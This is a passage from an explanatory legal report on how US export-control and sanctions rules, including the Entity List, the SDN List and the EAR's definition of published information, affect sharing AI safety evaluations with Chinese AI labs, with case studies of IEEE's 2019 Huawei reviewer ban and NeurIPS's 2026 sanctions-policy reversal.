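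On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule to close this gap. Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company becomes subject to the same licence requirements if listed organisations together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a Shanghai start-up and another owned 25 per cent, the start-up would be covered, although neither firm controls it alone. If its only listed shareholder owned 40 per cent, the start-up would not be covered, although a careful exporter would ask more questions. The rule does not extend a listing to a firm's owners, so the listing of Apex would not cover Alibaba.

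BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry also suspended its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months from 10 November 2026, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their latest trade talks. In *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES read the extension as more time for the truce.

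In December 2026 the older approach applies, so a legally separate subsidiary that is not itself listed can receive EAR99 material without a licence. But BIS has only suspended the Affiliates Rule, which will come back into force when the suspension ends if neither government acts. An email to a Zhipu joint venture that was lawful in early January might then need a licence a week later, even though the email, the recipient and the list had not changed.

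The rule would also make the sender's task harder. A researcher can check a name against the Entity List in a few minutes, but finding out who owns a private Chinese start-up may require Chinese-language company records and a lawyer. A company can afford that work, but a graduate student who wants to compare notes on an evaluation may give up.

### Other US lists

News reports often call any of these lists a "blacklist", but their effects on safety work differ greatly. Besides the Entity List, three could matter to an American researcher dealing with a Chinese lab.

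| List | Kept by | What it restricts | Unpublished EAR99 evaluation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Exports of items subject to the EAR, as each entry specifies | Usually needs a licence |
| SDN List | Treasury | Almost all dealings with the person, including services | Usually forbidden without authorisation |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Exports of a specified set of items | Usually needs no licence |
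| Chinese military companies list | Defense Department | The Defense Department's own purchases | Needs no licence because of this list |

The SDN List is the strictest because its ban on services applies even when nothing subject to the EAR changes hands. Coaching a blocked institute through a public paper could therefore be a violation, whereas the same session with an institute on the Entity List would not breach that list's restrictions if it stuck to what is in the paper. Sanctions law exempts existing publications from many of the Treasury's restrictions, so the main risk for researchers lies in services. Since 21 March 2024, when a BIS (2024) rule took effect, exporters have also had to consider the EAR when dealing with people blocked under a wider range of Treasury programmes.

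The Military End-User List names organisations that BIS considers military users under § 744.21, a rule that rarely affects ordinary evaluation know-how. The list is not exhaustive, so an exporter of items the rule covers must still ask whether an unlisted buyer is a military user.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, to its list of Chinese military companies. The list limits whom the Defense Department may buy from but does not require a licence for exports. An American lab can still send either company an unpublished EAR99 guide, but because of the listing it should check more carefully for any use by Chinese military intelligence.

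### What listing did to BAAI and Zhipu

BAAI is a non-profit institute that had been one of the main Chinese hosts for discussions of AI safety with foreign scientists. In March 2024 it helped organise a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western researchers agreed on dangers that AI developers should not be allowed to create. The United States added BAAI to the Entity List a year later.

BAAI immediately objected, saying it was shocked that the US government had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also said that its research is publicly accessible and that it had actively participated in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

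These points do not really answer the American charge, since an institute can publish its research, host safety meetings and also work for the military. BAAI's openness also does little to ease the restriction, which covers what Americans send to BAAI. An American can read everything BAAI publishes and speak at its public events, but an American company cannot send it an unpublished method for detecting models that deliberately underperform, even in return for a similar one.

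Zhipu's listing is more awkward for Washington. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and to work towards sharing information. Eight months later, Zhipu was added to the Entity List, so the American signatories needed a licence to share unpublished safety technology with it, and BIS was likely to refuse.

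In a statement reproduced by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis and would "not materially affect" its business. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI "adhering to the highest safety standards". Zhipu had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but its claim of little effect is plausible for public exchange, because Zhipu can read American papers and Americans can download the models that it releases openly.

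Others expected more harm. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) said the listing showed the "double-edged effect" of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government and was likely to affect both business confidence and cooperation abroad. It made this forecast the day after the listing, and there is little evidence that the listings ended particular safety exchanges.

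An older case shows how the damage might happen. After BIS listed SenseTime in October 2019, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with the company, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2019). University research that is free for publication is largely outside the EAR, so the listing did not necessarily require MIT to stop. But a university has to consider its equipment, unpublished data and reputation, and the easiest way to be safe is to end the project. Some organisations have gone further than the law requires, as when the engineering society IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers in 2019.

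### The case for listing, and against it

The US government's argument applies even to files that are not dangerous in themselves. BIS cannot easily track a file inside a Chinese company, and language models are general enough that the same team may serve banks and the army. A test that reveals a model's hidden abilities to its developer would also help the developer's military customers get more out of the model. If the government has good reason to think a lab works for the military, reviewing everything the lab receives is simpler than deciding which know-how is harmless. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) presented BAAI's listing as part of a package of 80 additions from several countries, aimed largely at military computing.

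An Entity List designation does not stop a Chinese firm from using published American research, including research that makes models more capable. Its limits on know-how apply to unpublished exchange, such as a private warning from one developer to another about a failure. Losing that warning is a small setback for a Chinese military planner, but it might matter more to Americans, who could also be harmed if a Chinese model escapes its developer's control. This is a more serious objection than the Chinese Foreign Ministry's routine complaint that Washington overstretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

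This objection is strongest for incident warnings and weakest for code and detailed methods, which a listed firm could put to other uses. BIS could treat the two kinds of material differently without removing anyone from the list. When it listed SenseTime and other companies in October 2019, it promised case-by-case review of certain items, including some for protection against chemical or biological agents, and kept a presumption of denial for the rest. It could write a similar allowance for safety material into the entries for Zhipu and BAAI, but any department on the interagency committee could block the change, because it would require a unanimous vote.

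## When information counts as published

Zhipu's engineers may read anything the San Francisco team publishes, so the team needs to know what BIS counts as published. Under § 734.7, a report on a company's own website counts even if no editor has seen it, but a printed manual the company sells only to approved customers does not.

### The general test

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published when someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". According to the FAQs to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), "unclassified" covers anything the government has not classified under its executive order on national security secrets, so a company does not make a report classified by stamping it "confidential".

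Information does not count as published if only a chosen group can get it, or if recipients have promised not to pass it on. BIS confirms in its FAQs that copyright is not such a restriction. If it were, hardly any journal article would qualify. Copyright stops readers from reprinting an article, but unlike a confidentiality agreement, it leaves them free to tell anyone what they learned.

BIS lists five routes to publication:

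1. subscriptions that any individual may buy without restriction;
2. libraries and other collections open to the public;
3. unlimited distribution at a conference or other gathering that the interested public can generally attend;
4. public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website that the public can visit;
5. submission of a manuscript, dataset or similar work to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.

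The list begins with "such as", so its entries are examples, and a team that makes its work public in another way can still qualify. Most safety teams will use the fourth route, which needs only an open web page.

A document in a library counts as published if the public can get access to it. BIS gives the example of a doctoral thesis on controlled technology that has not been published for general distribution. If the thesis is readily available in the university library, its author can send a copy to a colleague abroad. If the only copy is in a department office, the author may need a licence, unless the thesis came from fundamental research. A library that checks visitors' bags or identity cards for security is still open to the public.

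### The old official answers

For twenty years BIS printed its answers to common questions in the EAR, as Supplement No. 1 to part 734. On 1 September 2016 it removed them and put FAQs on its website instead. In the rule that made the change, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS reported that thirty commenters had objected because they feared that answers on a website would carry less weight and be easier to change. BIS replied that none had named a substantive provision missing from the new text.

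The old answers are no longer a sound basis for decisions. They still help show what BIS changed, because the definition changed along with them.

| | 2012 edition | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | "Generally accessible to the interested public" | Available to the public, with no restrictions on passing it on |
| Audience | Any member of the public, or a "community of persons interested in the subject matter" | The public; for subscriptions, any individual who wants one |
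| Price | No more than the cost of reproduction and distribution, unless an open library has a copy | No stated limit for subscriptions |
| Information not yet public | Excluded if it "will be published" | Excluded only through the provisions on submitted manuscripts and fundamental research |

In the old supplement, BIS told a consulting firm that its handbooks on designing chip factories were subject to the EAR because they exceeded the price limit. The firm sold them for about $15,000 each, though each cost about $500 to publish. Under the current text, a handbook that anyone may buy and discuss freely appears to be published whatever its price.

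Some doubt remains, because BIS said the new definition has "the same scope" as the old one. BIS left the handbook answer out of the FAQs, but it kept a price test for open conferences and factory tours, where any fee must be reasonably related to cost. An organisation that sells an expensive report on AI incidents can avoid the problem by placing a copy in a public library, which put the contents outside the EAR under the old rules too, even if the seller made a profit.

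### When the protection begins

The current definition covers information that someone "has made" available. § 734.3 now excludes only information that is published, whereas the 2012 edition also excluded information that "will be published". The San Francisco team's plan to post its report therefore does not allow it to email the report to Zhipu first. The exceptions are submitted manuscripts, under the fifth route, and fundamental research that its authors are free to publish and intend to publish, under § 734.8.

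In its FAQs, BIS states that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The team therefore needs no licence to post a file, even though posting makes it available in every country at once. It should check that the page works without a login before it sends Zhipu the link.

BIS does not require a web page to be well known or to stay up for any particular time. When it proposed the current wording in 2015, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" for this reason, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS answered only that published technology is not subject to the EAR. This seems to allow a team to post a report on an obscure site, but probably not at a long, unlisted web address that only Zhipu knows. Nobody else could find that page, so the team would in effect be sending a private message.

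A report's status is less certain if the team takes it down after a week. The words "has been made available" suggest that it still counts as published, particularly if readers have kept copies. BIS did not settle the point in 2016, so the team would be safer leaving a dated copy in a public archive.

### Publishing without asking BIS

A company may publish its own unclassified technology without asking BIS, apart from certain encryption software and firearm files. In 2015, another commenter was troubled that the proposed definition would let a company remove controlled technology from the EAR's scope by releasing it. BIS kept the definition, and it adds in its FAQs that the EAR "do not restrict your ability to publish information".

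Some of the team's test answers explain how to produce a listed toxin. The team would need a licence to send them to one colleague in Shanghai, but oddly, under the EAR it could post them publicly without one. Other laws might forbid posting them, and no responsible lab would do it.

The State Department takes a stricter view of military information. In 2015 it proposed that technical data under the ITAR should not count as public if someone had released it without government authorisation. Thirty commenters wrote to BIS to oppose the idea, and BIS replied that its own definition contained no such provision. A lab whose evaluation involves weapons should therefore determine which agency's rules apply before it posts anything.

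The freedom to publish belongs to the owner of the information. When someone pointed out in 2015 that the definition does not cover a post by anyone else, BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. If an employee leaks the team's report, its status under the EAR is unclear, so the company cannot safely treat it as already public and email it to listed firms. By contrast, a researcher who publishes after promising a government sponsor not to may break the contract and face penalties under other laws, but BIS does not use the EAR to enforce the promise.

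### Hard cases

An article behind a paywall is published if anyone may buy access. If a journal refused to sell to Chinese universities, its subscriptions would no longer be available "without restriction to any individual", but its articles would still be published if public libraries held the journal.

In the 1990s, BIS treated information on electronic bulletin boards as public if any subscriber in a given community could join and the author charged nothing. For a free site that requires registration today, the safer test is whether any member of the public can join. A site that gives an account to anyone with an email address should qualify. A site probably does not qualify if its owner approves each applicant or its users must promise to keep the contents secret.

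A lab may want to restrict access to its test questions, because AI companies could ruin the test by training their models on them. This is a sensible precaution, but the lab may then lose the exclusion, and with it the freedom to share the questions with a listed firm. The lab could instead publish the method with a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

**A report shared under a confidentiality agreement** is not published, no matter how many companies have signed. If the agreement expires, the recipients are free to share the report, but it remains unpublished until someone makes it available to the public.

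AI companies often release a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. They may black out passages that would help an attacker or a competitor, and only the visible text counts as published. When scientists leave a dangerous detail out of a paper, BIS likewise treats only that detail as subject to the EAR. A company that gives a Chinese institute the full version of a system card is exporting any technology in the blacked-out passages, and needs to classify only those passages.

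An article on a Chinese website that anyone can open counts as published under § 734.7, but a message to a closed chat group of 400 Chinese engineers does not. The section doesn't require the website to be American or the text to be in English. Similarly, BIS doesn't require a licence for a paper or talk merely because the journal or conference is foreign.

Staff at a Chinese platform may see an article before it goes live and may refuse to run it. The company would then have received something that never became public. A team can avoid this by posting the article on its own site first.

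Suppose the team emails a warning about a dangerous failure to fifty AI developers, ten of them Chinese, and tells them all that they may pass it on. The team has imposed no restrictions, but it has not made the warning available to the public. It would have had a better argument that the warning was published under the 2012 wording, which referred to a "community of persons". Under the current text, it should treat the emails as private exports and check whether any of the ten Chinese developers is a listed firm. Unless the warning contains only general advice, the team would do better to post it publicly before emailing it.

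The exclusion covers the contents of a published paper even when someone explains them privately. An American may translate the paper for a Chinese engineer, draw its argument on a whiteboard or point out the formula that answers the engineer's question. The exclusion does not cover results that the research team never wrote up, such as the failed attempts behind its choice of training examples.

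BIS used to tell Americans who wanted to work in a Chinese laboratory that the "application abroad of personal knowledge" gained in the United States was itself an export. It dropped that language from the rules in 2016, saying that the provisions on inspection and on oral and written exchanges already covered the point. The test in the current FAQs is whether the American releases technology that needs a licence. An expert may draw on twenty years of experience in a conversation about a published method without exporting anything, as long as the conversation reveals no unpublished technology. The separate limits on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence still apply.

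### Encryption software and firearm files

Even after publication, encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR under § 734.7(b) unless it is publicly available object code (the machine-readable version of a program) whose corresponding source code meets the criteria in § 742.15(b). A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk may not be. A safety team that has written a cryptographic verification program must therefore check § 742.15(b) before posting it.

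The other exception, in § 734.7(c), applies to technology or software for producing certain firearms, or their frames and receivers, when someone posts it on the internet in an electronic form ready for use in a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. It doesn't cover a history of rifle design or an essay on how printed guns work.

BIS added this paragraph when it took over control of many civilian firearms from the State Department. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) justified the paragraph by citing "important U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and said that people may still freely communicate ideas about such files. A court injunction kept the change from applying to the files until the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it on 27 April 2021, as Thompson Hine's *Transfer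 of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021) recounts. The new licensing rules applied from 26 May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

Publishing information usually takes it outside the export rules, but posting a file for 3D printing a firearm online triggers a licence requirement. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate, BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021) explains that BIS treats such a post as a release to every country. No licence exception is available, and changing the file type does not remove the requirement.

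### Why BIS leaves published information alone

Part of the reason is a Cold War policy on science. Under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should normally use classification when it needs to keep them secret. The directive concerns research rather than publication in general, and BIS based its definition of fundamental research on it. But when a commenter argued in 2015 that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funds, BIS called this "incorrect" and said the government could also control unclassified technology under the EAR.

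Another reason is the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", meaning rules that require official permission before speaking. The leading disputes about prior restraint and export control concerned encryption code in the 1990s.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, two computer programs and a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued, and after President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, he challenged the EAR as well.

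In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to post it burdened scientific speech. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that people write source code to be read, that a computer cannot run it until a program has translated it, and that speech does not lose its protection because it has a practical use.

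The majority also objected to the licensing procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and an applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the ruling lost its force as precedent later in 1999, when the court withdrew the opinion after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed the encryption rules, and the court never issued a new decision on the merits.

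Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that courts may consider what the code can do, and that a strong enough security interest could justify regulating it. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules.

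Together the cases protect a written safety paper very strongly. They protect a program less, because *Junger* lets a court weigh what the program does and *Bernstein* is no longer binding.

### Whether the government could control public information

BIS itself reasons in its FAQs on patents that anyone can get the information from the public record and pass it on, so it is "impossible to impose export controls that would restrict access". The same goes for a safety report on an open website. A rule against sending it to Zhipu would stop an American researcher from emailing a link, but Zhipu's engineers could still read the page. Enforcing the rule properly would mean blocking the page for everyone or making authors get permission before publishing, a requirement the judges in *Bernstein* condemned.

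The rule on firearm files weakens this argument. Controlling a file that thousands of people have already copied is futile, but a licence requirement for the first posting can work if the owner obeys it. BIS evidently thought this worth trying for files that a machine can turn into a gun. The First Amendment question remains open. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in 2021 because it held that courts could not review the State Department's decision to give up control of the files, and it did not decide whether § 734.7(c) restricts speech unlawfully.

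The exclusion is also less secure than it looks, because BIS wrote it and can amend it. BIS notes in § 734.1 that part 734 defines how far BIS has used the government's legal authority over exports, not the limits of that authority. Amendments can take years. BIS proposed the transfer of firearms in May 2018, received nearly 3,000 comments, and could not apply the rule on posted files until three years after the proposal.

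BIS limited § 734.7(c) to the online posting of files that fall under a few ECCNs and that equipment can use as they are. An AI safety paper does not fit that description, and a ban on posting one would face the strongest constitutional objections. Evaluation code is somewhat more open to control, since people both read it and run it. Model weights most closely resemble the gun files, because almost nobody reads them and a computer can use them directly. If BIS ever decided to control some AI material after publication, it would probably start with weights.

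## Drafts, peer review and joint papers with Chinese researchers

One of the five ways the San Francisco team might share its test is to send a draft to a co-author at a Chinese university, to publish together. The draft is not yet public, but under § 734.7(a)(5) a submission can count as published before the public has read it. Without that provision, an American scientist might have to classify an article before sending it to a journal in London.

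### What § 734.7(a)(5) requires

The paragraph covers most things that researchers send each other. The eCFR text lists written compositions, manuscripts, presentations, computer-readable datasets, formulas, imagery and algorithms, then adds "some other representation of knowledge". Source code is not listed, but § 734.7 applies to software as well as technology, and a program that scores a test represents knowledge in much the same way as an algorithm on paper. An unscripted remark on a video call is probably not covered, since the speaker is not submitting anything. For conversations, the team would need a different exclusion, usually the one for fundamental research.

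The sender must submit the material "with the intention that such information will be made publicly available if accepted". Acceptance need not be likely. But "such information" means the information in the submission, so a plan to publish ten pages does not cover forty pages of internal notes in the same email.

When an author works for a company, the author's intention to publish may not be enough. In its FAQs, BIS gives the example of a corporate scientist who wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. If the employer can still withhold the results, the scientist may need a licence. Once the employer has cleared them for publication and the scientist intends to publish, the EAR no longer apply, even if nothing has been published yet. These answers concern the fundamental research rule, but the same question would arise with a draft. The San Francisco team would be wise to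 get its company's permission to publish before it sends the report to China.

The paragraph also limits who may receive the submission:

- co-authors, and editors or reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications, whether American or foreign;
- researchers conducting fundamental research;
- organisers of open conferences or other open gatherings.

BIS added the researchers in its 2016 final rule; its 2015 proposal covered only the other two groups. BIS said the addition supports the principle that an intention to publish takes research outside the EAR. The change helps scientists who circulate a manuscript among colleagues before choosing a journal. A company's product team, an investor, a ministry or the organiser of a closed workshop fits none of the three descriptions.

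BIS applies the paragraph even to sensitive subjects. Under its FAQs, an author may send a paper on technology that needs a licence for every country except Canada to a foreign journal's editors for review, or to the organiser of an open conference abroad. None of the three descriptions mentions the recipient's nationality or employer. A qualifying submission is not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List does not restrict it.

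### Drafts sent to China

A research team may send a co-author at Tsinghua University a draft of a report it intends to publish, and would not need a licence even if some of the content matched an entry on the control list. The co-author must be genuine. BIS does not define "co-author", but officials would have good reason to doubt the arrangement if someone contributed nothing and was listed only so that the team could send them the file.

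If the co-author works for Zhipu, the team may send the same draft under the same paragraph. The risk lies in whatever else co-authors tell each other, such as how the company trained an unreleased model. Unless an exclusion covers that information, the team would need a licence to share it with the Zhipu co-author, though probably not with the one at Tsinghua. A team that writes with a listed firm's staff therefore has to limit its exchanges to what will go into the paper, or publish the rest as well.

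Asking for informal comments is different from asking for peer review. The paragraph refers to reviewers for journals and similar publications, which doesn't cover an engineer at a Chinese company who reads the draft as a favour. The engineer might still qualify as a researcher conducting fundamental research. Many company scientists publish their work and would have a fair claim, but someone who maintains a commercial chatbot would not. The team can send EAR99 material to an unlisted company anyway, so the answer matters mainly for engineers at listed companies such as Zhipu. The team's safest course is to post the draft publicly and then ask for comments, though it then can't use the comments to correct mistakes before everyone sees them.

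Suppose the report has an appendix of transcripts from the biological test, which the team will never publish, and the Tsinghua co-author wants to read them to check the scoring. The paragraph does not cover the transcripts, and the team would need a licence to send any that explain how to make a listed toxin. The rest of the report is still covered. The case is harder if the team meant to publish the appendix, sent it, and only later decided that it was too dangerous. BIS says in its answer on research results that a decision to restrict publication is "not retroactive". The earlier email therefore remains lawful, but the team may need a licence to send a corrected version.

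Code and raw results raise the same problem more often, because papers usually summarise data without publishing it. If the team intends to post the code and full logs alongside the paper, it can send them with the draft. If it intends to post only the paper, the code is ordinary unpublished software, which the team can send to Tsinghua as EAR99 but needs a licence to send to Zhipu. A shared online folder is riskier than an attachment because it tends to fill up with abandoned scripts and notes on unreleased models, and each file has its own legal status. The team should decide what it will release before it gives a listed firm's employee access.

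A journal's rejection does not change the status of a manuscript that the team has already sent to its co-author. The team can keep sending drafts while it intends to try another journal. If it shelves the paper, it no longer intends to publish, and on BIS's reasoning about withheld results any new transfer is an export. The status of the copy already in Beijing is less clear. Because it is of US origin and unpublished, BIS could argue that the co-author needs a licence to pass it to a listed firm. Posting the shelved draft on a public website would settle the question, if the company allows it.

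Drafts sent from China to the United States raise few problems under the EAR. BIS requires no authorisation to bring an item into the country, so a Chinese co-author can freely send a section to San Francisco. The American co-author's reply may contain technology, but if it consists of text for the joint paper, it falls under the same EAR paragraph as the draft.

### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

In May 2019 IEEE, a large engineering society and publisher incorporated in New York, misjudged how these rules apply to peer review. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May. In guidance dated 22 May, IEEE (2019) said that people from listed firms could remain members, subscribe to journals, speak at open conferences and submit papers, but could not see anyone else's submission until IEEE had accepted it. IEEE staff and volunteers could correct the grammar in their papers at any time, but could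 offer substantive technical comments only after acceptance.

Two days later, IEEE explained in FAQs that a journal's editor-in-chief who worked for a listed firm could keep that title but should let another volunteer receive new submissions. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019), a screenshot of an email telling editors to exclude Huawei colleagues from peer review soon spread on Chinese social media, and IEEE confirmed the policy on 29 May. In a statement that ITHome (2019) reproduced, IEEE predicted "minimal impact" on its members and promised to adjust the policy if the US government clarified how the EAR applied to peer review.

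Chinese scientists did not think the impact of IEEE's restriction on Huawei employees was minimal. Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the China Computer Federation, the main professional body for computer scientists in China, said it would suspend its dealings with IEEE. WRAL TechWire's *Tech group IEEE backs off barring of Huawei* (2019) quotes a joint statement in which ten Chinese scholars' associations declared that "Science has no borders".

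IEEE reversed the policy on 2 June, eleven days after the first guidance. Its president told members that IEEE had sought clarification from the US government and could now remove every restriction on Huawei employees as editors and reviewers (Moura, 2019, *A message from the IEEE President*). IEEE explained in new FAQs that these roles "fit within the published information exemption in the EAR". In its statement announcing the reversal, IEEE said it had imposed the restrictions only to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk. That risk was real, since violating the EAR can lead to prison.

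Neither Moura's message nor the new guidance quotes what the government told IEEE, but § 734.7(a)(5) supports the result. Since September 2016 it had listed foreign reviewers among the permitted recipients, whoever employed them. IEEE's first guidance quoted the clause on conference organisers but did not apply the clause on reviewers. IEEE's second reading does not bind BIS, but it is good evidence of how officials understand the paragraph because it followed direct contact with the government.

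After the reversal, IEEE still warned members in its new guidance that technical emails to a listed firm's employees might be subject to the EAR, and it left questions about private discussions to each person's own lawyer. It also kept those employees out of closed technical discussions at its meetings. A Huawei engineer can therefore referee a journal manuscript, but if the engineer and the author later correspond privately about unpublished work, they can no longer rely on the rule for peer review.

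### Why sanctions treat editing differently

IEEE could restore Huawei's reviewers because the EAR mainly regulate items rather than services. BIS explains in its FAQs that, apart from the controls on help to weapons programmes and a few other provisions, the EAR "do not control the provision of services as such". Editing a listed firm's paper is a service, so outside those exceptions the editor needs a licence only if the work releases technology subject to the EAR.

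If an author is on the SDN List, by contrast, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can treat editing the author's work as a violation, even if the editor reveals nothing the author did not already know.

In 1988 Congress limited this power with the Berman Amendment, which prevents the President from using the main sanctions statutes to regulate trade in "information or informational materials". OFAC reads the amendment as covering finished works, but not works that do not yet fully exist or substantive changes that an American makes to someone else's work.

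That reading left journals unsure how much they could edit a manuscript from a sanctioned country. On 30 September 2003 OFAC wrote to IEEE about papers from Iran. OFAC said that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing inappropriate words might "result in a substantively altered or enhanced product", and that IEEE would need a licence for such edits, according to the American Historical Association, which quotes the letter. Berman told OFAC that its restrictions were "patently absurd", according to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*.

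OFAC (2004) changed its position in a letter of 2 April 2004, deciding that ordinary peer review needs no licence. Reviewers may tell an author that the data do not support the conclusions, that an equation needs correcting or that the paper is too long. They must leave the author to decide what to change, and must not rewrite the paper. Copy editing is also exempt. But OFAC would treat "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof" as a prohibited export of services. A senior OFAC official told Physics Today that the ruling would apply to other publishers in a similar position.

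The Commerce and Treasury rules therefore differ most over joint papers. BIS lists co-authors first among the recipients in § 734.7(a)(5), whereas OFAC gives co-authorship as its main example of what an American may not do with a sanctioned author. The Berman Amendment also does not override the EAR. OFAC warned in the same letter that an author who sends information subject to an EAR licence requirement still needs that licence.

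In December 2004, OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004) went further for three countries by creating general licences, standing permissions that require no application. These allowed Americans to collaborate on writing, edit substantively, translate, and pay advances and royalties. The Iranian version remains in force as eCFR's *§ 560.538 Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*. It excludes dealings with the Iranian government, which for this purpose does not include academic and research institutions. It also does not permit services for developing or designing software, so an American and an Iranian could write a paper together about testing language models but could not rely on this licence to write the test program together. Nor could they use it to develop technology that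 the EAR specifically control, or to send anything subject to the EAR to a restricted end user.

None of these licences was written for China. An American who wants to write a paper with a blocked Chinese institute would need either an individual licence or a similar permission in the sanctions programme under which the Treasury blocked the institute.

Even peer review of a blocked author's paper may need a licence. The legal commentary *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities* quotes Treasury guidance exempting a review that only decides whether to accept an article as it stands. Under that guidance, a review that returns the article with editorial comments or general suggestions needs a licence. The guidance is stricter than the 2004 letter, and most journals and conferences send comments.

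The table compares the two sets of rules. It assumes that the American reveals no unpublished technology except what will go into a paper, and that the Chinese researcher acts for the organisation.

| What the American does | With a firm on the Entity List | With an institute on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a published paper | No licence | Generally exempt |
| Peer-reviews the other side's paper for a journal | No licence | Exempt under the 2004 letter if the reviewer does not rewrite it; doubtful under the stricter guidance |
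| Writes a paper with them for publication | No licence | Usually forbidden without authorisation |
| Advises them privately about a public paper | No licence, unless the advice supports weapons or military-intelligence work | Usually forbidden without authorisation |

### NeurIPS and the sanctions search

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, confused these lists. A foundation in California runs the conference, which selects papers by peer review. Baptista reported for Reuters that it had previously refused submissions only from organisations on the SDN List.

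On 23 March the foundation released its handbook for authors. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that, under a new rule, the foundation could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to OFAC's general sanctions search, which returns names from several Treasury lists besides the SDN List. One of these lists names Chinese military-industrial companies whose shares Americans may not buy, a restriction that does not cover peer review. As a result, the rule appeared to bar AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk.

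On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Two Tencent scientists declined senior roles. Objections also came from outside China. *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not referee that year. On the same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) describes the barred institutions as those on the SDN List, but that was the old rule. On 27 March CAST announced that it would stop taking applications to fund members'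 attendance at NeurIPS and would support other conferences.

NeurIPS backed down later that day, four days after releasing the handbook. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It changed the link to point to the SDN List and said its policy now matched those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large publisher of computer science.

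NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page now bars submissions from any SDN and from anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS accepts submissions from institutions that are not SDNs, so a Huawei or Zhipu author can submit even though both companies are on the Entity List. The page still wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. It also describes peer review for an SDN as "strictly prohibited", which goes beyond the 2004 letter but fits the stricter guidance. NeurIPS does not define "affiliated", so a professor with a part-time post at a blocked institute might reasonably wonder whether to submit.

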